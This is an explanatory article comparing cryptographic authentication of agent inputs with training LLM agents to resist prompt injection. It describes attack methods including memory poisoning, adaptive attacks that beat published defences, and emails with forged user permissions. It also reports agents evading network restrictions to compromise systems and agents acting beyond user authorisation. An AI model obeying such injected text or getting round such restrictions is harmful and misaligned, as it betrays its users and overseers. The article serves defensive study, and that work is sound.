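# Authenticating where an agent's input comes from, compared with training the agent to resist manipulation

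## Two ways to protect an agent from deceptive input

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, sending email, running code, or steering a drone or robot. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe the usual arrangement in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. A user states the task in ordinary language, the model turns it into a plan, and the program executes the plan through tools, which are interfaces to other software. In most agents, the results then go back to the model, which uses them to choose its next step.

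A model's context is everything it has as input at one moment, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and a growing amount of text from web pages, emails and program outputs. Strangers may have written most of it. The model processes it all as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in the sequence guarantees that a line from a web page counts for less than a line from the user. As David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Programmers fixed a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never run the data as a command, but language models have no separate slot for data.

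In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in a model's input to make the model act against its user's intention. The injection is indirect when the text is in material the agent reads while working. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. An attack can do more harm when the agent has tools and a memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes how an untrusted document or website could plant instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, making it send the user's later conversations to an attacker's server.

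Machines that sense the physical world have a related problem. A satellite receiver calculates its position from faint radio signals, and a transmitter that imitates those signals can make it calculate a false one. This is spoofing, the presentation of a false signal or identity as a genuine one. A spoofed signal contains no instruction, so the confusion of data with commands cannot be the whole problem. In both attacks, the system acts on input whose source it cannot check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a web browser is better off because it mostly loads scripts from explicit addresses over encrypted connections, and so has a record of which site supplied them. An agent seldom has a comparable record for an instruction it encounters during a task.

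One way to protect an agent, which many defenders have tried, is to make the model itself hard to deceive through training or careful prompting. This is called model-level robustness. *RAISED* (2026), for example, aims to make a model behave in the presence of injected text just as the original model would without it. This approach requires nothing from outside sources, such as signatures, and the agent can still use whatever it reads. But the model only tends to resist deception, with no guarantee, and the strength of that tendency can only be determined by measuring it.

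The alternative is to authenticate input, checking that it comes from its claimed source and is unaltered, and to use ordinary program code outside the model to limit what unauthenticated input can cause. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. David C relays a looser rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email would have only the stranger's privileges.

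*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers must treat the model as an untrusted component, because attackers repeatedly defeated hardened image classifiers and have so far done the same to hardened language models. It grants that a robust model leaves less for the other defences to stop. The two approaches also overlap in some systems. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), for example, builds information about the source of text into the model itself. Many systems also ask a person to confirm sensitive actions. This is a form of endorsement, in which a trusted party decides to let untrusted data influence an action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

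### The refund request

Suppose an employee in a finance office asks her AI assistant to deal with the travel claims in her inbox. The assistant can read her mail and issue payments. In one email, the sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it.

The email is an example from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), which uses it to show that searching for hidden commands misses a large part of the problem. The email need not look suspicious, and the same wording could be legitimate or fraudulent depending on whether the department head approved the refund. If the approval is real, paying is correct and refusing is a failure.

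They prove this by dividing what the agent observes into verified evidence *z* and unverified claims *u*, then comparing two possible worlds with the same *z* and *u*, one in which the approval is genuine and one in which an attacker invented it. The agent can decide only on what it observes, so it pays with the same probability *p* in both worlds. It refuses the genuine claim with probability 1 − *p* and pays the false one with probability *p*. These two error rates add up to 1 whatever *p* is, so training can change *p* but cannot lower both.

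More evidence can let the agent tell the two worlds apart. A call to the department head, an entry in an approvals database or a signature on the approval adds something to *z* that differs between them. Many real attacks are clumsier than this one, and a wary model may well catch them from their wording alone. The proof also doesn't establish that indistinguishable worlds exist in any given deployment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say this depends on what the agent can verify. They expect the ambiguity to become common as agents work with less supervision, because an attacker can invent any sort of context and each checking mechanism covers only some contexts.

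### Hashes, keys and certificates

Cryptography supplies part of the missing evidence. Its simplest tool is the hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. The same message always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a very different one. For a secure hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash. A hash by itself reveals accidental damage, but it does little against an attacker who can replace both the message and its hash. Protecting against that attacker requires a secret the attacker doesn't know.

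With a message authentication code (MAC), the sender and receiver share a secret key *k*. The sender computes a short tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the message *m* and sends both. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the tags. Someone without *k* cannot produce a matching tag. This method is fast and suits two machines under one owner, such as a sensor and its controller. However, either key holder could have made the tag, so it cannot prove to a third party which of them did.

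A digital signature removes the need for a shared secret. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a message, the signer usually hashes it and computes a signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone can then check the signature using the message and the public key. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a successful check assures the receiver that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The receiver can also show the signature to others as evidence, which NIST's 2023 *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls non-repudiation. Cameras that sign photographs and satellites that sign navigation messages rely on the same idea.

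But a public key is only a long number, and the receiver still has to learn whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates, usually sign them with intermediate keys, which are in turn certified by a more closely guarded root key. Browsers and operating systems carry a trust list of the roots they accept. To check a website, the software follows the chain of signatures upward until it reaches a root on the list. If a private key leaks, the authority revokes the certificate, declaring it void before its expiry date, and everyone who might rely on it then has to be told.

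News that a key has been compromised does not always reach the programs that trust it. In October 2026, a researcher named Wayne showed that eight intermediate keys of the certificate authority eMudhra were compromised by using each one to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026) states that a holder of any of these keys could impersonate any website or service. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on 17 October, the day Wayne reported them, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. Many other programs never check revocation lists and needed a software update before they would reject the certificates. One was the Mac's built-in version of curl, a command-line tool of the sort coding agents use to fetch web pages. Withdrawing trust also disrupted legitimate websites. Mozilla's *eMudhra* entry in its public bug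 tracker links to reports that two Indian government websites would no longer load.

A signed message also stays valid when someone sends it again, so an attacker can record a genuine refund approval and reuse it later for another refund. Freshness checks prevent this attack, known as replay. The signer can include the date or a running number in the signed text, or the receiver can first send a random number that the signed reply has to contain, which shows that the signer produced the reply after the request. Unsigned dates offer very little protection. One tactic that worked in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests was a fake message from the user, dated later than a real restriction so that it seemed to lift the restriction.

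Authenticating input depends on cryptography, which can turn out to have weaknesses. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, though it affected no system in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They named no algorithms and see no immediate threat to the public. NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which include two signature schemes approved in August 2024, do not share these flaws, which is a good reason to build new authentication checks on them.

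### What a valid check proves

A valid signature proves only that somebody used this key on these bytes and, with a freshness check, that they did so within a certain time. Wayne's eight signatures were valid, but eMudhra made none of them. Linking the key to a person depends on the certificate and on how well the owner guards the key. Even when that link holds, the finance assistant must settle four separate questions before it pays.

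| Question | In the refund case | What a valid signature on the email contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Did the email come from the colleague whose name it bears? | Ties it to a key, which a certificate ties to a name |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed the amount or the bank account since? | Exposes any change after signing |
| Truth | Did the trip take place, and did the department head approve the refund? | Nothing directly |
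| Authority | Is this department head entitled to approve a payment of this size? | Nothing; the company's rules have to settle it |

NIST lists source authentication and data integrity authentication as distinct services, though one signature commonly provides both. Verifying a signature cannot establish whether a message is true or authoritative. A colleague with a valid key can sign a false claim, either by mistake or dishonestly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also holds that authentication establishes origin but not safety or correctness, so a signature must never confer trust automatically. A signed manual from a known software maker might justify looser restrictions on an agent that follows it, but only if a policy has authorised this beforehand.

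Still, a designer can often turn a question of truth into one of origin by requiring a different signature. The colleague's signature on the email doesn't show that the department head approved the trip. An approval signed by the department head, naming the trip, the amount and the date, lets a program check that she did. It doesn't show whether the trip took place or whether the amount is within her spending limit.

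### The attacker

A security claim means little unless it specifies what the attacker can do. In the usual threat model, the attacker writes or influences some of the outside content, such as web pages, documents or tool outputs, but does not control the model's parameters, the system prompt or the user's request. The attacker also has no prior control of the enforcement code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes that code in the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the rest of the system to be secure. This base also includes the operating system, the policy and the reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action the model requests. If the defence uses signatures, the attacker also does not have the honest parties' private keys.

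Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows everything about a system's design except the key, and a fair test of an agent rests on the same assumption. An attack designed with this knowledge is called adaptive. *RAISED* considers only static attacks, which its testers choose without regard to the defended model, so a good result is weak evidence about an opponent who has studied the system. It does report utility, the share of legitimate tasks completed, alongside the share of attacks that succeed, because a model that stops using its tools is very hard to attack but useless.

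Much depends on the assumption that the enforcement code can be trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a possible attacker of its own reference monitor and gives an example. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the model-level safeguards switched off, agents used a shared software package service to get around their network restrictions, then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them. The paper attributes this to faulty implementation, because the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf and the restrictions did not cover that route. That seems right, but a designer who trusts the enforcement code has to find every such route before the agent does.

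## What training the model to resist manipulation achieves

Developers can make a model harder to deceive by training it to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the parts of its context by authority. The system prompt usually comes first, then the user's request, then web pages, emails and tool outputs. During training, developers show the model contradictory texts of different rank and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. The model learns a habit of deferring to higher-ranked text, which works only as well as the model recognises which text is which. Willison (2026) describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models rely more on the style of a passage than on the tags marking whose text it is. Text from the user could override a model's safety training if it was written in the style of the model's private reasoning.

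StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts the request and the data in separate fields with reserved markers between them. Ordinary code removes those markers from incoming data so that an outsider cannot fake the boundary. StruQ also fine-tunes the model, continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples in which the data field contains an instruction and the right answer ignores it. SecAlign instead trains on pairs of answers, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the injected instruction, and makes the first more probable relative to the second. Its developers later applied the method to Meta's Llama models under the name Meta SecAlign.

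A classifier leaves the agent's model unchanged. It is a separate, usually much smaller model, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain an attack. If the estimate is too high, the program blocks the text. The classifier is trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known injections. The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model reads the request last.

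Most of these defences let almost nothing through on fixed collections of known attacks, but the instruction hierarchy did worse. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means every attack succeeded.

### Attacks designed for each defence

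In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested how well twelve published defences of this kind hold up when the attacker knows about them. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten were tested against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model.

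For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. The automated attacks all ran in a loop that proposed some text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the text. In one, a language model wrote the candidates and reinforcement learning updated that model after each round. Another used a genetic algorithm, which kept the best candidates and had a language model vary them. A third used gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, but this was unreliable on text. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

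Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with built-in injections, but the genetic algorithm succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case tested. Three of the four classifiers failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

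A defence named MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call must have come from something in the data. The genetic algorithm beat MELON 76% of the time when it had no information about how MELON worked. When it was given the full design, it succeeded 95% of the time by finding text that had different effects in the two runs.

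The successful texts often included false claims about their source or purpose. Most of those that worked against the fine-tuned models imitated system-level instructions, so the models had learned to reject commands in the data field but not false claims about where a command came from. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers resembled routine office messages, such as a company policy requiring one extra step. A classifier strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

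The experiment shows that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is almost no evidence about an opponent who adapts. It provides much weaker evidence about how difficult a real attack would be, since Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their automated attack on the classifiers also received the classifier's confidence score after every try, which a stranger sending email would not normally see. They mostly kept each defence's original benchmark, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences.

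Other attacks on the same two training methods had more varied results. Narisetty and colleagues cite a gradient attack by Jia and colleagues that scored between 0.80 and 1.00 against StruQ. Against SecAlign, it scored 0.88 on one benchmark and 0.46 on another. Better training might also help. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became robust only when their developers kept generating new attacks against the current model throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had used. None of the twelve defences authenticated the source of outside text, so the experiment did not test authentication. Enforcement outside the model may not do better either, because Narisetty and colleagues warn that its developers have also relied mostly on fixed benchmarks.

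People were still better attackers than programs. On a selected subset of the tests, the genetic algorithm succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together beat every defence in every scenario. But there were hundreds of competitors with many tries each, and one attacker with one email would do far worse.

### Repeated attempts and newer models

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company, for the model Anthropic released in November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts the rate was 33.6%, and with a hundred it was 63.0%. Rival models did worse, with rates of up to 92%. (Narisetty and colleagues describe the same three figures as results for coding agents, whereas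 The Decoder mentions no such restriction.)

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time and a hundred about 99% of the time. The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist nearly every attempt. A persistent attacker therefore sometimes fails, but a 63% success rate is still far too high for an assistant that makes payments and reads mail from anyone. When Anthropic announced the model's results, it wrote that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem".

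The rates have fallen a long way since then. The table gives figures from 2026, mostly from Anthropic's system cards, the testing reports it publishes with its models. VentureBeat reported the February figures. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June system card, reported the coding figures for Fable 5, and The Decoder reported the figures for Opus 5.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
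|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards | 1, then 200 | 17.8%, then 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
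| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |

When two models took the same test, the newer one did much better. Comparing results across different tests is risky. In coding, Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in February, yet the later Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 2.09%. The attacks had probably improved, though the newer model may have been easier to attack. The setting also matters a lot, since Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in one environment but most attacks succeeded in another. The table describes the position in mid-2026, and Anthropic has released more models since July, including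 Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed that model's system card in November.

Outside tests also suggest that strong models have become hard to attack with simple injection. Willison reports that a programmer, Fernando Irarrázaval, gave an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 a file of secrets and invited the public to extract them. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The assistant's only special protection was a short list of rules in its prompt, such as never to reveal credentials because of something in an email.

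Anthropic then commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test coding agents. Its testers attempted 720 attacks across 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. All three models ran in "auto mode", in which a classifier also vets the agent's actions. The result is impressive, but 72 scenarios is not many. Even if they were a random sample of what attackers do, zero successes would be compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4% of scenarios. Willison, who would like to believe the problem is solved, asked for more independent confirmation.

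Within weeks, in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a counterexample, an attack on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that worked about 80% of the time with Opus 5 in auto mode. The agent downloaded an archive, and harmless-looking code then loaded a malicious file from it. One of Willison's readers correctly objected that this was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. The success of training was therefore narrow. It had made the model very good at ignoring planted commands, but untrusted input could still do harm in another way. In a few runs the model noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the model's attempt.

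Commercial products can also lag behind the best results. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot alter the user's new document and copy the instructions into it, so that they spread from file to file. Microsoft had known about the problem for 144 days by then, and according to Willison, no available fix covered the whole class of attack.

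Even so, training has advantages that authentication lacks. It needs no cooperation from outside senders, very few of whom will sign anything for the benefit of someone else's agent. It also applies to every input, including a malicious message that carries a valid signature because its sender is dishonest or has lost control of a key. And a model-based check can catch dangerous actions more reliably than a person. In a study by Anthropic that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that at some point asked permission to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused. Auto mode, the model-based check, would have blocked 89% of the commands and let the rest through.

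### False context in place of false commands

Attackers can also avoid using commands, as the refund email showed. To analyse such attacks, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type of information it is and the conditions under which it may be shared. For example, a doctor may send test results to a specialist with the patient's consent, but should not send them to the patient's employer.

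Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the theory to an agent's actions. In their account, an attack supplies a false value for one of these features, such as a false sender or permission, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

To test this, they built 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one version, the sender claimed an authority they did not have, for instance by saying that company policy had already cleared the recipient's assistant to send confirmations. In the other, the sender said only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version used the vocabulary of a typical injection.

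Two versions of Prompt Guard had to distinguish the attack emails from the harmless ones. Their AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so guessing gives 0.5. The test is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because whether the assistant may reply depends on what the user asked it to do, and they saw only the email. But people also deploy them this way, and more training on emails alone would not give them the user's request.

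In the next experiment, a mail assistant that could send replies received the emails. In half of the cases, the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have replied. In those cases, Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those with a false claim of authority. The same model with SecAlign training did worse, replying to 85.1% and 88.2% respectively. When the user had authorised replies, both models sent them more than 97% of the time.

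The false claim itself made a difference of only three or four percentage points. The larger failure was that the models replied without authorisation, which the system prompt encouraged by telling the assistant to act without asking whenever an action was appropriate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tentatively suggest that SecAlign's training had taught the model to resist the form of known injections, or had assumed a simpler situation in which outside content should never lead to action. The result shows that a model can do well on injection tests and still misjudge what its user has permitted, but it comes from one fine-tuned model on one task, so it cannot establish that safety training in general makes agents more gullible.

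Neither model sent an email in response to 4,300 ordinary injections that people had written for a public contest. Here the drawback of the training was fewer warnings. Both models also had instructions to warn the user about suspicious content, and the original flagged 89.8% of the attacks while the SecAlign version flagged 54.6%.

A third experiment let the attacker adapt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant running on the same model, to get it to send a reply its user had not authorised. The attacking model knew the assistant's system prompt. In each of 150 scenarios, it had three separate series of up to fifteen tries, and after every failure another model explained how the assistant had interpreted the false claim. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

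The most common tactic was to invent an earlier message in which the user gave permission, and quote it in the email thread. The assistant then treated the permission as the user's own words. This is close to agent data injection, in which attacker-written data passes for trusted data. When given the original email, the same model had recognised that the permission was a stranger's claim and had flagged the email as an attack.

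The best of these emails also worked on other models without any changes, succeeding 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. Even if a real attacker gets no feedback from the victim's assistant, they may therefore succeed by practising on another model first. However, the forbidden action was usually a routine reply, and a model might be harder to trick into making a payment. Stronger models released since may also handle these emails better.

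Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tried attacks that were meant to rely on persuasion alone, without invented quotations or claims of consent. The emails might say that everyone else had already confirmed, or that delay would harm the user. The attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the result as illustrative because the attacking model kept breaking the rules and inventing permissions.

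Agents can also fail when no one is attacking them. In 300 scenarios, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asked for something outside that permission. With no earlier exchanges to go by, three models carried out 30% to 36% of the unauthorized requests. When the models had already seen some legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

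In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted internal task and also to send an outsider a message that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message 65% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 6%. When the user added that all outside communication needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude never sent it, and GPT-5.2 sent it 12% of the time. A clear instruction to a capable model was a very effective defence against this kind of mistake.

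### Whether outside evidence escapes the argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian follow these experiments with an informal impossibility argument. They argue that whatever rule an agent follows, an attacker can describe a situation in which the rule would permit the harmful action. Tightening the rule then blocks people who really are in that situation. The proof about the genuine and false refund requests makes one part of this argument exact, because the two error rates add up to 1 and so cannot both be below 50%.

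The proof stops applying once extra evidence makes the two situations look different. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention three sources of such evidence: cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, a question to the user, and a check against outside records.

Authentication is well suited to catching the forged quotation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian attribute the successful attacks to the absence of verifiable provenance. If the user's real messages carried signatures, a program could look for one on the quoted permission and find none. The 96.7% success rate was measured on an assistant that could not check who wrote the quoted text. This result supports adding such a check, but the experiments did not include one, so they do not show how much it would help.

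How far an agent can escape this trade-off depends on its job. A second result in the paper covers every combination of checks an agent could use. If each combination leaves at least one action for which a genuine and a fraudulent situation look alike, the trade-off never disappears completely. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect this condition to hold often, though they do not prove it. That is plausible for a general assistant that handles whatever arrives in an inbox. It is less plausible for an agent that only pays refunds listed in an approvals database, because its designer can name in advance the few facts that must be true and require evidence for each.

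Other claims are much harder to check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the company may lose the account. A signature could prove which colleague wrote the email, but not whether the client is really waiting or whether the user would want the assistant to reply for that reason. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose that the model judge what the situation calls for, while a separate system layer checks the claims behind that judgment. They also want developers to train models on pairs of cases that look alike but differ in what the user has authorised.

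## Signing the text that goes into a prompt

In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, an assistant mistook an invented quotation for its user's words because it had no way to check who had written it. In several designs, ordinary program code labels each piece of text with its origin, protects the label with cryptography and passes both to the model in the prompt.

### Prompt Fencing

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) divides a prompt into segments and encloses each one in a pair of tags called a "fence". Formally, a fence is a triple (*C*, *M*, *σ*), where *C* is the content, *M* is the metadata and *σ* is a digital signature over both. The metadata give the segment's type (instructions, content or data) and its trust rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted). They can also include the source and the time of signing.

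The code that assembles the prompt creates the signature. It puts the metadata in a fixed order, so that the same labels always produce the same string, and joins them to the content. It then hashes the result and signs the hash with the application's private key *SK*:

*σ* = Sign(*SK*, H(*C* ‖ *M*))

The symbol ‖ means joining two strings. A security gateway, a separate program between the application and the model, recomputes each fence's hash and checks its signature with the public key. If any fence fails this check, the gateway rejects the whole prompt. An attacker can write text that looks like the end of an untrusted fence and the start of a trusted one, but cannot sign the new fence without the private key.

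The model does not check signatures itself. It receives a short list of rules, followed by the fenced text. The rules are to carry out instructions only from trusted fences and to treat everything in an untrusted fence as data to analyse.

In the finance office, the software could sign the system prompt once and reuse that fence for every request. The employee's request is harder to rate. Peh suggests "partially trusted" for text from logged-in users, but the rules let the model follow instructions only from trusted fences, so the designer would have to rate her request as trusted for the assistant to act on it. The email asking for a refund would get the type "content", the rating "untrusted" and the inbox as its source.

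The application's signature on the email's fence shows that the office's software labelled the text as an untrusted email and that nobody has changed the text or the label since. It doesn't show that the colleague wrote the email, which would take a separate check of the sender. The model could also follow every rule, including the one against obeying untrusted instructions, and still pay a fraudulent claim. The employee asked it to deal with travel claims, so it has to use the email's contents as data, including the sentence about the department head's approval.

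Signing adds little if one program labels the text and passes it straight to the model. That program could remove any fence tags from incoming text, as StruQ does with its reserved markers. Signatures are more useful when labelled text passes through databases or other services before reaching the model, for example when software fences documents on arrival and stores them for later. Replay then becomes a concern, because the published checking algorithm verifies the signature but not the age of the timestamp. The gateway would need a separate rule about how old a fence may be.

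### The test on restaurant reviews

Peh tested the scheme in October 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rated restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. Half of the reviews contained a fake end-of-review marker followed by an instruction to give a particular rating. Each model rated 100 reviews three times without fences and three times with them, which gave 300 injection attempts per condition across the two models.

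Without fences, 260 of the 300 attempts succeeded: 141 of 150 against Claude and 119 of 150 against Gemini. With fences and the accompanying rules, none succeeded. Creating and checking the fences took 0.224 seconds per 100 samples, or about 2 milliseconds per request. That was 0.043% of the total running time, nearly all of which was spent waiting for the models.

The drop from 260 to 0 came from text the model read, namely the tags around the review and the rules about trust ratings. Cryptography played no part, because these attempts did not try to forge a fence and the gateway had nothing to reject. Peh calls the use of tags and rules simulated awareness, since neither model was trained on fences, and expects models with such training to do better. A condition with the same tags and rules but no signatures would have isolated the effect of signing, and it would probably also have scored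 close to zero. Spotlighting also combines markers with instructions, and it looked almost as good until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to it.

The signatures did matter in one additional test, in which the attacker's text closed its own fence and opened a fake trusted one with an invalid signature. The gateway rejected the prompt before the model saw it. This was a single trial, but that is less of a weakness here than in a test of the model, because the protection depends on the signature scheme and correct code, and cleverer wording would not help the attacker.

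The experiment left out most of what an agent faces. Peh's list of untested attacks includes indirect injection through retrieved documents, false claims about the speaker's role, and plain persuasion. The models had no tools to misuse, and no attacker adapted to the fences. Peh reports no accuracy figure for the harmless reviews, so the effect on utility is unknown. Peh calls the result a proof of concept that needs much broader testing.

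### Signed instructions and a hash-chained history

An agent also writes new instructions for itself as it works. When asked to analyse sales figures, it may write an instruction to search a certain report, which leads to another instruction. A malicious document can influence any of these instructions. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, try to tie each new instruction to the user's original request.

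Their authenticated prompt contains a text, an identifier, a link to the parent prompt that led to it, a policy and a signature. It also carries the text and signature of the root prompt, the user's first request. The policy consists of a set *A* of allowed resources, a set *D* of denied resources and some constraints, such as a spending limit. When the agent derives a child prompt from a parent, ordinary code combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

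*A*(child) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(organisation)

*D*(child) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(organisation)

The child can therefore use only what all three policies allow, and a denial in any one of them blocks a resource. The code keeps the strictest version of each constraint. A checking program at each tool verifies the signature and runs the tool only if the combined policy permits it.

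Suppose the employee's root prompt denies access to payroll records. If an email leads the assistant to request a salary, the request fails because every later prompt inherits the denial. But the root prompt has to allow refunds, so a fraudulent refund goes through unless another rule blocks it.

The agent uses its own key to sign the derived prompts, including any that a hostile email led it to write. A valid signature therefore identifies the agent and the policy but doesn't show that the user wanted the action. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their scheme doesn't verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions.

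Authenticated context protects the agent's stored history in a similar way. After each step, the system computes a new hash from the previous hash *Hₙ*, the signature *σ* on the agent's request and the result that came back:

*Hₙ₊₁* = SHA-256(*Hₙ* ‖ *σ* ‖ result)

The hashes use SHA-256, a standard hash function. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes all the later hashes. Every request also contains a running number, which prevents replay. Each history belongs to one user or agent, so others cannot write to it.

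If someone edited the stored history to add a manager's approval, this hash chain would reveal the change. It would not reveal that the quotation in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests was invented, because the quotation came in an email the assistant was entitled to read, and the chain would preserve that email as received.

### What the theorems and tests cover

Rajagopalan and Rao prove four theorems about these policies. Permissions never grow from a parent to its descendants, a denial stays in force for all later prompts, no chain of prompts exceeds a fixed length, and no descendant can reach a resource that the root prompt denies. The proofs are short. Intersecting the allowed set with another can only remove resources from it, and taking the union of the denied set with another can only add to it. The length limit holds because the checking program rejects longer chains.

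The theorems cover only how policies pass from one prompt to the next. They don't show that the model will detect an injection or that the policy is sensible. Rajagopalan and Rao call policy writing the biggest limitation ("garbage in, garbage out").

They also report detecting 100% of attacks with no false positives. The figure covers six categories of attack, and an appendix lists 24 variants with the defence that should stop each one. They do not say how many trials they ran or how many harmless requests they used to check for false positives. They ran the tests themselves on a system built on the MACAW platform, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security. The result may well be right for the listed cases, but it is weak evidence about attackers who choose their own methods.

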